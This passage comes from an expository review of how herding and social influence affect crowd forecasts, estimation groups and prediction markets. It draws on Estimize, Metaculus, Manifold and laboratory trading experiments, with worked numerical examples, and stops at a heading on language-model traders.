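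Suppose there are ten forecasters whose signals have a variance of 1, and each after the first gives half the weight to their own signal and half to the running average. The second forecast is then half made up of the first person's signal, so that signal accounts for 75% of the average of the first two. When the nth person reports, every earlier signal keeps a fraction (n − ½)/n of its weight in the average. The first signal ends with a weight of

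$$\frac{1.5}{2}\times\frac{2.5}{3}\times\cdots\times\frac{9.5}{10}\approx 0.35$$

In a blind average, each signal would have a weight of 10%. Here the second signal ends with 12% and the tenth with 5%. The variance of the mean is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.175 instead of 0.10, so the mean is only as precise as one from about 5.7 independent forecasters. But the tenth forecaster's own variance falls from 1 to about 0.30.

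The result depends on how much weight people give their own signals:

| Weight on own signal, after the first forecaster | Variance of the mean | Effective number | Tenth forecaster's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (blind) | 0.100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 9.4 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 5.7 | 0.30 |
| Best for each forecaster (50% for the second, falling to 22% for the tenth) | 0.276 | 3.6 | 0.22 |

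With each row down the table, the tenth forecaster becomes more accurate and the group becomes less accurate. Forecasters who see only the running average and care only about their own accuracy would choose the last row, while an investor who uses the consensus would want them to choose the first.

In the model, a signal's weight depends only on when its owner reports. On Estimize, it also depended on who the owner was. Da and Huang measured each user's influence with PageRank, the algorithm that Google invented to rank web pages. Users score highly if many others view their forecasts, especially if those viewers are themselves widely viewed. The score had no relation to how accurate a user's forecasts were on average. (A later passage in the same paper does call influential users more accurate, which contradicts this finding.)

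People who viewed the page gave even less weight to their own evidence when many influential users had already forecast. Whether this harmed the consensus depended on what the influential users knew. When the company's share price was falling, the final consensus became less accurate if they had forecast above the consensus and more accurate if they had forecast below it. In Roddel (2019), *Following the crowd*, Da describes the extreme case, in which everyone copies one influential user and the consensus matches that user's forecast.

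### When an aggregator can recover the lost information

In the example of ten forecasters, the private signals are still recoverable from the forecasts. Each forecast is half the person's own signal and half a running average that anyone can calculate from the earlier forecasts. If the running average is 100 cents and the next person forecasts 106, that person's signal must have been 112. More generally, if the nth person gives a weight of w to the running average, their signal is

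$$y_n=\frac{f_n-w\,c_{n-1}}{1-w}$$

An aggregator who knows everyone's weight and the order of the forecasts can recover all ten signals and average them, which brings the variance back to 0.10. The loss comes from averaging the forecasts as though they were independent.

The same is true of perfectly rational forecasters who each see the forecast immediately before theirs. As Dasaratha and He's result implies, the tenth forecast then reflects all ten signals and has a variance of 0.10. The plain mean of the ten forecasts has a variance of 0.171, so the aggregator would do better to use only the tenth.

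In a cascade, by contrast, the third person in the urn game guesses A with either ball, so no calculation can recover which ball they drew. Da and Huang point out that cascades are rare in earnings forecasts, which can take any value. They can still occur if people copy the consensus exactly, in which case w = 1 and the formula divides by zero. People also find it hard to extract information from one another's actions. In an experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants who saw only what the others did performed no better in larger groups than in groups of four, but those who also saw the others' signals performed better in larger groups.

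On a real platform, the aggregator doesn't know how much weight each forecaster gave the running average, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than herding. If the ten forecasters ignored one another but the aggregator corrects as though each had given the running average half the weight, the variance rises from 0.10 to 0.218, more than the 0.175 that uncorrected herding would have produced. Estimize's logs recorded who had opened the page but not how much it had changed their forecasts. Collecting blind forecasts avoids the problem, because the aggregator no longer has to estimate the weights.

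### Overconfidence and the points scheme

As in the urn game, people who trust their own evidence too much do worse themselves but help the group. In the table, forecasters who give 80% of the weight to their own signals are much less accurate than they could be, yet the group loses almost no accuracy. Da and Huang suggest that overconfidence may be one reason why the Estimize consensus is more accurate than Wall Street's.

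Another likely reason is that Wall Street analysts tend to make their short-term forecasts too low, which Schafhäutle and Veenman attribute partly to companies liking to beat them. In their data for 2012 to 2020, companies met or beat the analysts' consensus 74% of the time and the Estimize consensus 62% of the time. A further likely reason is that the crowd's forecasts were more recent, with a median age of 18 days compared with 68 for the analysts'.

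Overconfidence helps only if people have evidence worth adding. If one of the ten forecasters has a signal with a variance of 20 and reports it unchanged, the variance of the blind mean is 0.29, which is worse than any row of the table. The group would be better off if that forecaster copied the others.

Estimize's scoring encourages people to use their own evidence. Forecasters earn points for being more accurate than Wall Street and lose them for being less accurate. Rewards and penalties grow exponentially with how bold the forecast is, and Estimize keeps the exact formula secret. Professional analysts have more to lose by standing out, so they may herd more than Estimize's users. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) found that analysts' forecasts from 1987 to 2004 were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual results. They attribute this to herding,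 but shared information could produce a similar pattern.

The Estimize results may therefore not carry over to groups with different incentives. The forecasters could also always see Wall Street's consensus, which, as Da and Huang note, gave even the least informed blind users a reasonable number to start from. In a group without such a starting point, hiding the group's own consensus could lead to many more wild guesses.

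The same conflict between individual and group accuracy occurs outside finance. Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* compared people who chose between two answers independently with people who voted in turn and saw the earlier votes. On 25 questions, the independent voters produced more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, they produced 24 correct majorities to the other group's 17. Seeing earlier votes still made individual voters more accurate on average, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. In a second experiment with 100 voters per question, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult questions the majority was still wrong at the end if the first few voters were wrong.

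Other experiments had found that seeing other people's votes makes the majority more accurate. Frey and van de Rijt point out that everyone in those experiments first voted independently and could then revise their vote.

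## Estimation crowds and forecasting teams: when exchange helps

In most experiments on numerical estimates, people also write down a blind estimate, learn something about the others' estimates, and answer again. The first person's answer therefore can't influence all the later ones, as it could on Estimize, where the consensus was less accurate when people could see it. How this exchange affects the average depends on who changes their mind and on whether members share numbers, reasons or new evidence.

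### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, where the only information they could receive from one another was numerical, and gave five estimates for each question. Estimates within 40% of the truth earned money, with more for closer estimates, and agreeing with the others earned nothing. On two of the questions, students did not see one another's estimates between rounds. On another two they saw the group's mean, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds.

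The ordinary mean was a poor summary of these estimates because a few people guessed far too high. Switzerland registered 198 murders, but the mean of the first estimates was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so gives huge guesses less influence. The geometric mean of the first estimates was 174.

Diversity fell sharply when students saw the others' estimates and barely changed when they didn't. But the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues explain that most estimates were too low and the displayed mean was too high, so students who moved toward the mean usually moved toward the truth. They warn that this might not happen with other questions.

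The study's case that influence undermines the crowd rests partly on where the truth fell among each group's 12 estimates. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between its two middle estimates, less if it lay further out, and 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Seeing other people's estimates lowered this score by about one point. It also made students more confident in their answers, although the group's answer had hardly improved. An outsider who took the narrow range of estimates as a sign of certainty would have been misled.

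Later researchers interpreted the same data differently. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate. This follows from the formula that explained the Estimize results, and Becker cites a 2011 reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed it. Some of the students' extra confidence was therefore justified, since they were rating their own estimates and not the group's. Becker also argues from simulations that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy. The Zurich results are good evidence that close agreement after an exchange is a poor guide to accuracy, but they don't show that exchange makes the average estimate less accurate.

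### Networks with and without a hub

Becker's thesis includes a larger experiment, which he published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd who were wearing hats. Most participants belonged to networks of 40 people. They first estimated on their own, then twice saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In 13 of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In another 13, one randomly chosen person, the hub, had many more connections than anyone else. Eight control groups of 40 revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

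In the evenly connected networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and the error of its median by 12%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3%, and neither the mean nor the median changed significantly, so practice doesn't explain the improvement.

The networks with a hub lost just as much diversity, but on average their means and medians did not reliably improve. The group's estimates followed the hub's, so the error of the mean fell by 43% when the hub's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The distance between the hub's first estimate and the group's first mean correlated at 0.92 with the change in the group's mean.

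Following a hub isn't always worse than averaging. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a centralized network depended on how the first estimates were distributed. The Zurich data suggest why. A student's first estimate was closer to the truth than the ordinary mean about 79% of the time, so a group that copied one randomly chosen member would usually have done better than one that converged on its mean.

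### Why the mean can move toward the truth

If everyone in an evenly connected network gave the same weight to other people's estimates, the group would converge on its original mean, so members would become more accurate but the mean would not change. In Becker's experiment, the mean improved, which he attributes to accurate people being more resistant to changing their estimates. The size of a person's first error correlated at 0.41 with the size of their revision. Part of this is automatic, since people with poor estimates tend to be further from the others and so have further to move, but the correlation was still 0.25 after Becker allowed for that distance. Becker reports that Madirolas and de Polavieja found the same tendency in the Zurich data in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015).

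A simple model shows how this moves the mean. Suppose that person i first answers xᵢ, and then moves a fraction sᵢ of the way toward the group's mean, x̄. The new mean is

$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(x_i-\bar{x})$$

The sum divided by n is the covariance between people's estimates and how far they are willing to move. If the two are unrelated, the mean doesn't change. If people with high estimates move less than people with low ones, the mean rises.

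Suppose that three people make these estimates, and that the third is more stubborn than the others:

| Person | First estimate | Fraction moved toward the mean | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60% | 72 |
| 2 | 70 | 60% | 76 |
| 3 | 110 | 20% | 104 |
| Mean | 80 | | 84 |

The exchange moves the mean from 80 to 84. If the truth is 100, the stubborn person was the most accurate and the error of the mean falls from 20 to 16, but if the truth is 70, that person was the least accurate and the error rises from 10 to 14. An observer who saw only the estimates couldn't tell whether the exchange had helped.

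The members' average squared error falls in both cases, from 867 to 459 if the truth is 100 and from 567 to 399 if it is 70. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) shows that this is typical, because diversity usually falls by more than the group's error rises. When the truth is 70, the group's squared error rises by 96 but diversity falls by 264, so the members' average squared error falls by 168.

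Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, in which estimates became more similar 90% of the time. People who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in most of the conditions where the group's mean got worse, except in networks with a hub, where their chances were about even. People can therefore usually expect to benefit from consulting a group before making their own decision, but not if they plan to average the group's answers.

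Giving accurate members too much influence can also make the group's estimate worse. Suppose two people estimate 90 and 108 and the truth is 100. The second is more accurate, but if the first adopts the second's answer, the mean moves from 99 to 108. The best member of a group is often less accurate than the group's average, so a group that converges on its best member's estimate loses the benefit of averaging.

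How strongly people resist revising their answers may also be a worse guide to their accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Becker cites research in which confident people were more accurate on such questions only when the majority was right. When the majority is wrong, the most confident people tend to be wrong too, and exchange may reinforce the mistake. This could help explain why the sequential voters in Frey and van de Rijt's experiments had trouble correcting early errors on difficult questions.

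Becker concludes that organizations should manage who communicates with whom instead of trying to keep people independent. But an aggregator needs both the blind estimates, made before any exchange, and the revised ones to see who resisted changing their answer. Madirolas and de Polavieja propose using that resistance to improve the group's estimate. The aggregator can give resistant members more weight when past questions suggest that they know more, and otherwise use the mean of the blind estimates.

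### Adding reasons

Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved by a similar amount whether they saw others' individual estimates or only the average. Seeing others' reasons could help more than seeing their individual estimates, because people could judge whether an unusual estimate rests on knowledge or on a mistake.

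Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, 2014) suspected that the Zurich groups had failed to improve because they exchanged only numbers. They asked University of Pennsylvania students 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building. Some worked alone. Others first made estimates without seeing anyone else's, then chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, where they could see everyone's estimates and confidence and explain their own.

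After chatting, individuals gave significantly more accurate estimates on 12 of the 16 questions, while people who worked alone didn't improve on any. The result was the same whether the experimenters paid people for their own accuracy or for the accuracy of the group's median. However, the groups exchanged both reasons and numbers, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons contributed. It also measured individual accuracy, which usually improves even when people exchange only numbers.

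Gürçay and colleagues model each revision as a weighted average of the person's first estimate and the group's median. In a group of ten, someone who expects to beat seven of the others gives their own estimate 70% of the weight. Whether this helps the median depends on how well people can judge their own estimates, and Gürçay and colleagues cite earlier studies in which confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

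Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested whether discussion improves the aggregate itself. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), 5,180 people in a live audience answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one minute of discussion was enough to improve the aggregate. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the initial individual estimates, and averaging just four groups' answers gave a more accurate result than averaging the whole audience's initial estimates.

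Averaging alone can't explain this, since four groups contain only 20 people. In a crowd of thousands, the average's remaining error comes mostly from shared mistakes and wild guesses, so discussion must have reduced one or both. Becker reports that Navajas and colleagues surveyed participants afterward and found that giving arguments for estimates was an important part of the discussions. An argument can correct a mistake that most people would make on their own, which averaging their blind estimates can't do. But Navajas and colleagues did not include groups that exchanged only numbers, so here too it is uncertain how much the arguments helped.

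Keeping the groups separate limits the damage when a discussion goes wrong. Suppose 100 people have independent errors with a variance of 1 and form 20 groups of five. If each group settles on its members' average, the mean of the group answers equals the mean of all 100 estimates and has a variance of 0.01. If the most talkative person decides each group's answer instead, and talkative people are no more accurate than anyone else, the variance of that mean is 0.05. If all 100 people hold one discussion and the most talkative person decides, the variance is 1. Pilgrim and Becker note that open discussion tends to give some people this central role, because they are more talkative or persuasive than others.

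### Forecasting teams

Forecasters can exchange new evidence as well as reasons, and they have much longer than a minute to do it. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, most of them between a month and a year away. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to teams, whose members could share news and challenge one another's reasoning online.

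According to the research group AI Impacts, the project found that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, and that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the "wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%. AI Impacts takes these percentages to mean reductions in the Brier score. Accounts differ on whether the 23% refers to all teams or only to teams of the best forecasters. The 10% is more relevant to an ensemble, because even an average of people who never communicate usually beats a typical individual.

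Random assignment means the teams' advantage can't come from better forecasters choosing to join them. It could still come partly from motivation, since people may work harder when teammates depend on them. Sharing evidence makes teammates' forecasts more alike, as in the example of ten people who pool their signals. The team's answer can still improve if members find facts that none of them would have found alone.

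The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their results don't isolate the effect of teamwork, because the project had selected them for their accuracy. One superforecaster told AI Impacts that their forums often had an appointed "red team" to look for arguments against the consensus. This gives someone a reason to voice objections that members might otherwise keep to themselves.

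### Metaculus and its hidden period

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events by stating probabilities. Its community prediction is a median of each forecaster's latest prediction, with more weight on recent ones. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens because the first few predictions might bias later ones. Forecasters can also exchange reasons and news in the comments.

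Unlike Estimize, Metaculus doesn't require users to forecast before they see the aggregate. People who arrive after the hidden period can see it before making their first forecast, unless they turn it off in their settings. The hidden period protects against a few early mistakes influencing everyone else's forecasts, but it doesn't ensure that each forecaster contributes a blind forecast.

Data from resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus show little sign that many forecasters copied the median without much thought, though critics suspected that the site's old points system rewarded this. The middle half of the predictions spanned 22 percentage points on average when a question had four forecasters, and 21 points when it had 32. If people had copied the median more as the crowd grew, this range should have narrowed.

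A steady range doesn't rule out herding, though. If everyone after the first few forecasters moved halfway toward the median, the range would be narrower from the start but wouldn't shrink much further. Changes in the median are better evidence. A crowd that herds recovers slowly from its early errors, so its median tends to keep moving in the same direction. In the earlier model of ten forecasters who each give half the weight to the running average, the change between the second and fourth forecasts correlates at about 0.4 with the change between the fourth and eighth. On Metaculus, the direction of one change didn't predict the direction of the next.

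Further analysis found some copying. Forecasters chose the current median unusually often, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five. But most people seem to have contributed something of their own. In a later comparison, the median of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records on each question never clearly beat the median of everyone. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, the best few did worse on average than all the others combined. If the others had mostly been copying, they should not have had this advantage. But part of the advantage may have come from timing, because a large crowd updates more often than a few people do. A direct test would randomly vary who can see the community prediction, as the Estimize experiments did with the consensus.

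## Human traders in prediction markets: the price as the ensemble's answer

Metaculus users can turn off the community prediction before they forecast, but traders in a prediction market can't avoid seeing the aggregate, because it is the price at which they trade. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance values the contract at 70 cents, so at a price of 60 cents they expect to gain 10 cents by buying. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so people read the price as the market's probability for the event.

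Unlike a mean or a median, the price gives more influence to people who bet more. If traders bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption, the price at which purchases equal sales is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. For example, if a trader with $300 thinks an event is 80% likely and a trader with $100 thinks it is 40% likely, the price is 70 cents.

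Traders can also learn from the price. If it is far from what they believed, they may conclude that other people know something they don't and revise their own estimate. This can lead to herding, as on Estimize. But a market also pays people to disagree with the aggregate when it is wrong.

### Why the simple cascade cannot form

In the urn game, a correct guess earned the same amount however many people had already made it, but in a market each purchase raises the price of the next. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that this prevents the simple cascade. In its model, a market maker sets the price equal to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. Someone who knows only about those trades agrees with the price and has no reason to trade. A good private signal raises a trader's estimate above the price and a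 bad one lowers it below, so a trader with a signal always expects to profit by trading on it. Each trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, and the market maker adjusts the price to reflect it.

Cipriani and Guarino, in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, used this model in an experiment. An asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A good signal multiplies the odds on 100 by 7/3, and a bad one multiplies them by 3/7. If the first two traders buy, the odds rise from even to 49 to 9 and the price from 50 to 84.5. The third trader then faces these choices:

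| Third trader's signal | Estimated value | Expected gain from buying at a fixed price of 50 | Expected gain from buying at 84.5 | Expected gain from selling at 84.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 92.7 | 42.7 | 8.2 | −8.2 |
| Bad | 70.0 | 20.0 | −14.5 | 14.5 |

If the price stays at 50, the third trader buys whether their signal is good or bad, and a cascade begins. If the price has risen to 84.5, a trader with a bad signal sells, and the price falls back to 70. This trader still thinks the asset is probably worth 100, but sells because the price overstates that probability.

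The argument holds only if something other than the price determines the asset's value. If a contract paid out according to its own final price, traders might gain more by guessing what others will do than by using their private signals.

### When following the crowd is rational

Following other traders can still be rational if traders know something about the situation that the market maker doesn't. Avery and Zemsky show that herding can occur when traders are uncertain both whether anything has changed the asset's value and how.

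For example, suppose a contract pays 100 if a bill passes, the bill has an even chance of passing, and there is an even chance that a private vote count has leaked. If there was a leak, every trader has heard a version of the count that is right 70% of the time. If there wasn't, traders buy and sell at random. Traders who have heard the leak know it happened, but the market maker doesn't. After two purchases, the market maker puts the chance of a leak at only 54% and sets the price at 68.5. A third trader who has heard bad news values the contract at 70, as in the previous example, and so buys despite the news.

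The herding in this example lasts only one trade. The third purchase makes a leak seem more likely, so the market maker raises the price to 74. The next trader knows the third would have bought with either signal, so learns nothing from the purchase. If the next trader's own signal is bad, they still value the contract at 70, so they sell. Avery and Zemsky find more generally that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market maker allows for it. But prices can be badly wrong for a while if people are also uncertain about how good other traders' information is.

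Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, find that people herd only if their private signals make extreme outcomes seem more likely than moderate ones. Suppose that a share could be worth 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely, and that a trader's private signal has a 50% chance of occurring if the share is worth 0, 10% if it is worth 50 and 40% if it is worth 100. At first, the trader values the share at 45 and sells at the price of 50. Other people's purchases then change the market's probabilities for the three values to 10%, 40% and 50%, which raises the price to 70. Because the trader has largely ruled out the middle value, the trader now values the share at 76 and follows the crowd by buying, even though the private signal is the same. Signals that favor moderate outcomes can have the opposite effect and make people trade against the crowd.

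Trading costs can also stop private information from reaching the price. In Cipriani and Guarino's market, four good signals bring the price to 96.7. At that price, a trader with another good signal would expect to gain only 1.8 by buying, and a trader with a bad signal only 4 by selling. If each trade costs 5, nobody trades, whatever their signal, and the price stops moving. This cascade of inaction starts only after strong evidence has accumulated, so the price favors the wrong value about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for the urn cascade. Higher costs would stop trading sooner and leave more errors uncorrected.

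### What traders did in the experiments

Cipriani and Guarino recruited 216 students in New York and London. In each round, 12 students traded in turn after drawing a colored chip as their private signal. In some sessions the price stayed at 50, and in others it moved after each trade as the theory requires. In a third version the price moved but the students couldn't see the earlier trades. The most informative decisions came when purchases outnumbered sales by at least two, or the reverse, and a student's chip contradicted the majority:

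| Decision when the signal contradicted the majority | Fixed price | Moving price | Moving price, earlier trades hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded with the majority | 52% | 12% | 24% |
| Followed own signal | 22% | 46% | 43% |
| Did not trade | 26% | 42% | 33% |

The moving price greatly reduced herding, as Avery and Zemsky predicted. Some of the remaining 12% was probably ordinary error, because students went against their own signal 10% of the time even when purchases and sales were equal. Seeing the earlier trades also did not make students more likely to follow them.

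But many students failed to use their information in other ways. The share who didn't trade rose from 16% when the price was near 50 to 33% when it was close to 0 or 100. Students also traded against both their own signal and the crowd in 19% of the cases where they could have, for example by selling at a high price despite a good signal. Economists call this contrarian trading. It pulls the price back toward its starting point, whereas herding amplifies the effect of early trades, but both leave a private signal out of the price. The final price was on average 12 points from where it would have been if everyone had followed their signals, and in 14% of rounds it was more than 30 points away.

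Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, ran a similar experiment online with more than 6,400 people, including 267 management consultants. Participants chose between two assets, one of which would be worth 10 and the other nothing. They followed their own signals between 50% and 70% of the time, and the consultants did no better than the others. Drehmann and colleagues found that, after controlling for price, a run of earlier traders choosing the same asset had almost no effect on the next choice, but the price itself had a large effect. In one version, people whose signal favored an asset bought it about 85% of the time when it was cheap and about 50% of the time when it was expensive.

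In the version where people had to choose one of the assets, the final price differed from the full-information price by more than 20% in three-quarters of the groups. Prices were usually too moderate, whereas herding would have made them too extreme. When signals were right 60% of the time, participants in this version followed theirs 65% of the time. If their departures had been random, a trade would have pointed to the better asset only 53% of the time, providing about three-tenths as much evidence as a private signal.

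Contrarians may have suspected that earlier traders had made mistakes and pushed the price too far. Trading against the price sometimes paid off when prices were extreme. When the price had moved more than two points from its starting level, contrarians who had to choose an asset earned an average of 0.9, and they would have lost as much by following their signals. Physicists followed the theory most closely and psychologists least, but the psychologists earned more. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants still followed their own signals only about 65% of the time when they could see everyone's earlier signals and so had no need to trust other people's judgment.

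In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2008) repeated their experiment with financial professionals, who also seldom herded when the price moved with the trades. In another version, where the professionals were uncertain whether anything had happened to change the asset's value, herding increased, though by less than theory predicts, and contrarian trading disappeared. A moving price therefore prevents most herding in the laboratory, but it doesn't ensure that the price reflects traders' private signals.

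### Who would pay for a private signal

The participants in these experiments received their signals for free. Real traders have to spend time or money on research, which creates a problem that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. As Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments* explains, if prices reflected everything traders knew, nobody would pay for information to trade on. But if nobody did, prices would have nothing to reflect.

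Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, and $15 of research would show whether the event's true chance is 50% or 70%. A trader who can buy or sell 200 contracts at 60 cents expects to make $20, so the research is worth doing. If the price jumped to the correct value as soon as the trader placed an order, the research would earn nothing, so nobody would do it and the price would stay at 60 cents.

This differs from herding because people never acquire private signals. They can read the results of other people's research in the price instead. People will keep doing research only if some of their information stays out of the price long enough for them to profit from it. Those profits have to come from someone, such as less informed traders or a sponsor. In one version of their experiment, Cipriani and Guarino had students set the prices, and had to pay them a fixed amount because they would lose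 money on average to traders with private signals.

*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) finds a similar division of labor in a real prediction market. It identifies traders whose trades add a significant amount of information to the price, while the combined effect of everyone else's trades looks like noise. A market with many traders may therefore have far fewer who contribute information.

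Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, studied many experimental markets in which they knew exactly what each trader knew. They estimated that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. Grossman and Stiglitz would expect prices to miss some information when research is costly, but the shortfall could also come from traders not using what they know, like many of those in the experiments above. Either way, someone with a private signal can't assume that the price already includes it.

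### Herding in real markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what private signals traders have. If many people buy at once, they may be copying one another or reacting to the same news. *Herding behavior in prediction markets* (Tai, Gulthawatvichai and colleagues, 2023) studied the records of 1,943 people who bet on financial prices with British spread-trading firms between 2010 and 2012. The study compared more and less informed traders and found much more herding than earlier studies had, especially among the less informed.

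An earlier version of this research appears to be in a thesis by one of the researchers. In *Insights into irrational financial trading behavior*, Gulthawatvichai (2014) analyzed trades in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, over intervals from five minutes to an hour. The thesis separates more informed traders from less informed ones by the size of their stakes, the profitability of their accounts and the success of their trades, and examines how each group's buying responds to earlier buying. These patterns are consistent with herding but can't show that anyone ignored a private signal. The results are also weak evidence of how herding affects a prediction market's price, because spread-trading firms take their prices mainly from the underlying market, not from their own customers' bets.

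Horse races are a better test of the price because the winner is soon known. On a betting exchange, odds of 4 mean a successful £1 bet returns £4, which implies a 25% chance of winning. Sung, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Prediction Market Forecasts by Detecting and Correcting Possible Over-reaction*, examined 6,058 markets on the exchange Betfair. In some periods, horses whose odds had been falling won less often than the odds implied, and horses whose odds had been rising won more often. Bettors seem to have overreacted to price movements.

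This is the opposite of the excessive moderation in Drehmann and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that laboratory traders knew how accurate everyone's signals were, whereas bettors have to guess whether a price movement came from someone with inside knowledge. Sung and colleagues suggest that some bettors "follow the money" for this reason. This resembles the case in which Avery and Zemsky found that herding could distort prices. Since the errors follow a pattern, Sung and colleagues could use earlier price movements to correct the forecasts.

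### Random shocks to 817 markets

One way to test how much traders rely on the price is to move it without any new information and see how they respond. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did this in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet a play currency on questions about politics, technology, sport and other topics. During the experiment, users could convert their winnings into donations to charity. For each market, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to buy until the price rose by 5 percentage points, sell until it fell by 5 points, or leave it alone.

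The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the markets they had raised and those they had lowered. If other traders had relied only on independent evidence and had enough money and interest to act on it, this gap should have closed quickly. Instead it shrank slowly:

| Time since the trade | Remaining gap (percentage points) | Share of the shock undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
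| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The last row includes a few markets that had already settled. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points. Rasooly and Rozzi later ran a smaller experiment in which they moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Other traders again undid part of the shock, but a gap remained throughout the week of measurements.

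Each lasting error was small. If prices would otherwise have been well calibrated, an error of 2.8 points, which is half the gap after 60 days, would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0008. More importantly, a trade based on no evidence can affect the aggregate for two months.

Traders may have taken the new price as evidence and revised their beliefs toward it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader moves a fraction λ of the way from their own belief to the price, much as Estimize forecasters moved toward the consensus. If λ is 1, traders believe whatever the price implies and never undo the shock.

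Thin trading could have the same effect. In a simulation, 11 traders who learned nothing from the price undid only about 40% of the shock. They disliked risk and had limited money, so they stopped betting before they had fully restored the price. The outsider's bet worked like the arrival of another trader with a strong opinion. The 40% reversal is close to what happened on Manifold after 60 days, but the match could be a coincidence, since the simulation's traders and their wealth were not modeled on particular markets.

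An observer who sees only the price can hardly distinguish these explanations. A trader who moves their estimate halfway toward the price halves their disagreement with it, and so bets about half as much against it. A trader who kept the original estimate but had half the money would also bet about half as much.

After a week, traders had undone 33% of the shock in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. This gives some support to the thin-trading explanation, although traders had undone only 37% even in the quarter of markets with the most traders. Where Metaculus had a forecast for the same question, traders had undone 47% of the shock, compared with 23% elsewhere. This suggests that people relied less on Manifold's price when they had another estimate to consult, but only 9% of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus, and the difference was significant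 only at the 10% level. Questions on both sites may also attract more attention. A stronger test would show randomly altered prices to some traders and then ask them for their own probabilities.

Traders also had little to gain from correcting the price, even if they noticed the error. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, worth $2 as a donation. At a price near 50%, someone who recognized such a shock and fully reversed it could expect to gain less than 10 cents. In the real-money experiment, the average shock cost $15.72, and reversing it would have earned about 60 cents if the price was near 50%. Manifold charged 5% on withdrawals, so anyone who deposited money just for that trade and then withdrew it could expect to lose money.

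Larger markets probably correct such errors faster. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a racetrack experiment, published by Colin Camerer in 1998, in which the effects of large random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, although Camerer also canceled the bets before the races. Traders on Polymarket, a much larger prediction market, exchanged about $7 billion in 2024. Correcting a 5-point error in its busiest markets would earn a trader far more than the few cents available on Manifold. On an obscure question with a few dozen traders, one person's mistaken bet can distort the price for weeks, and later traders cannot distinguish it from an informed bet.

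## Language-model traders: inferring private information from a price

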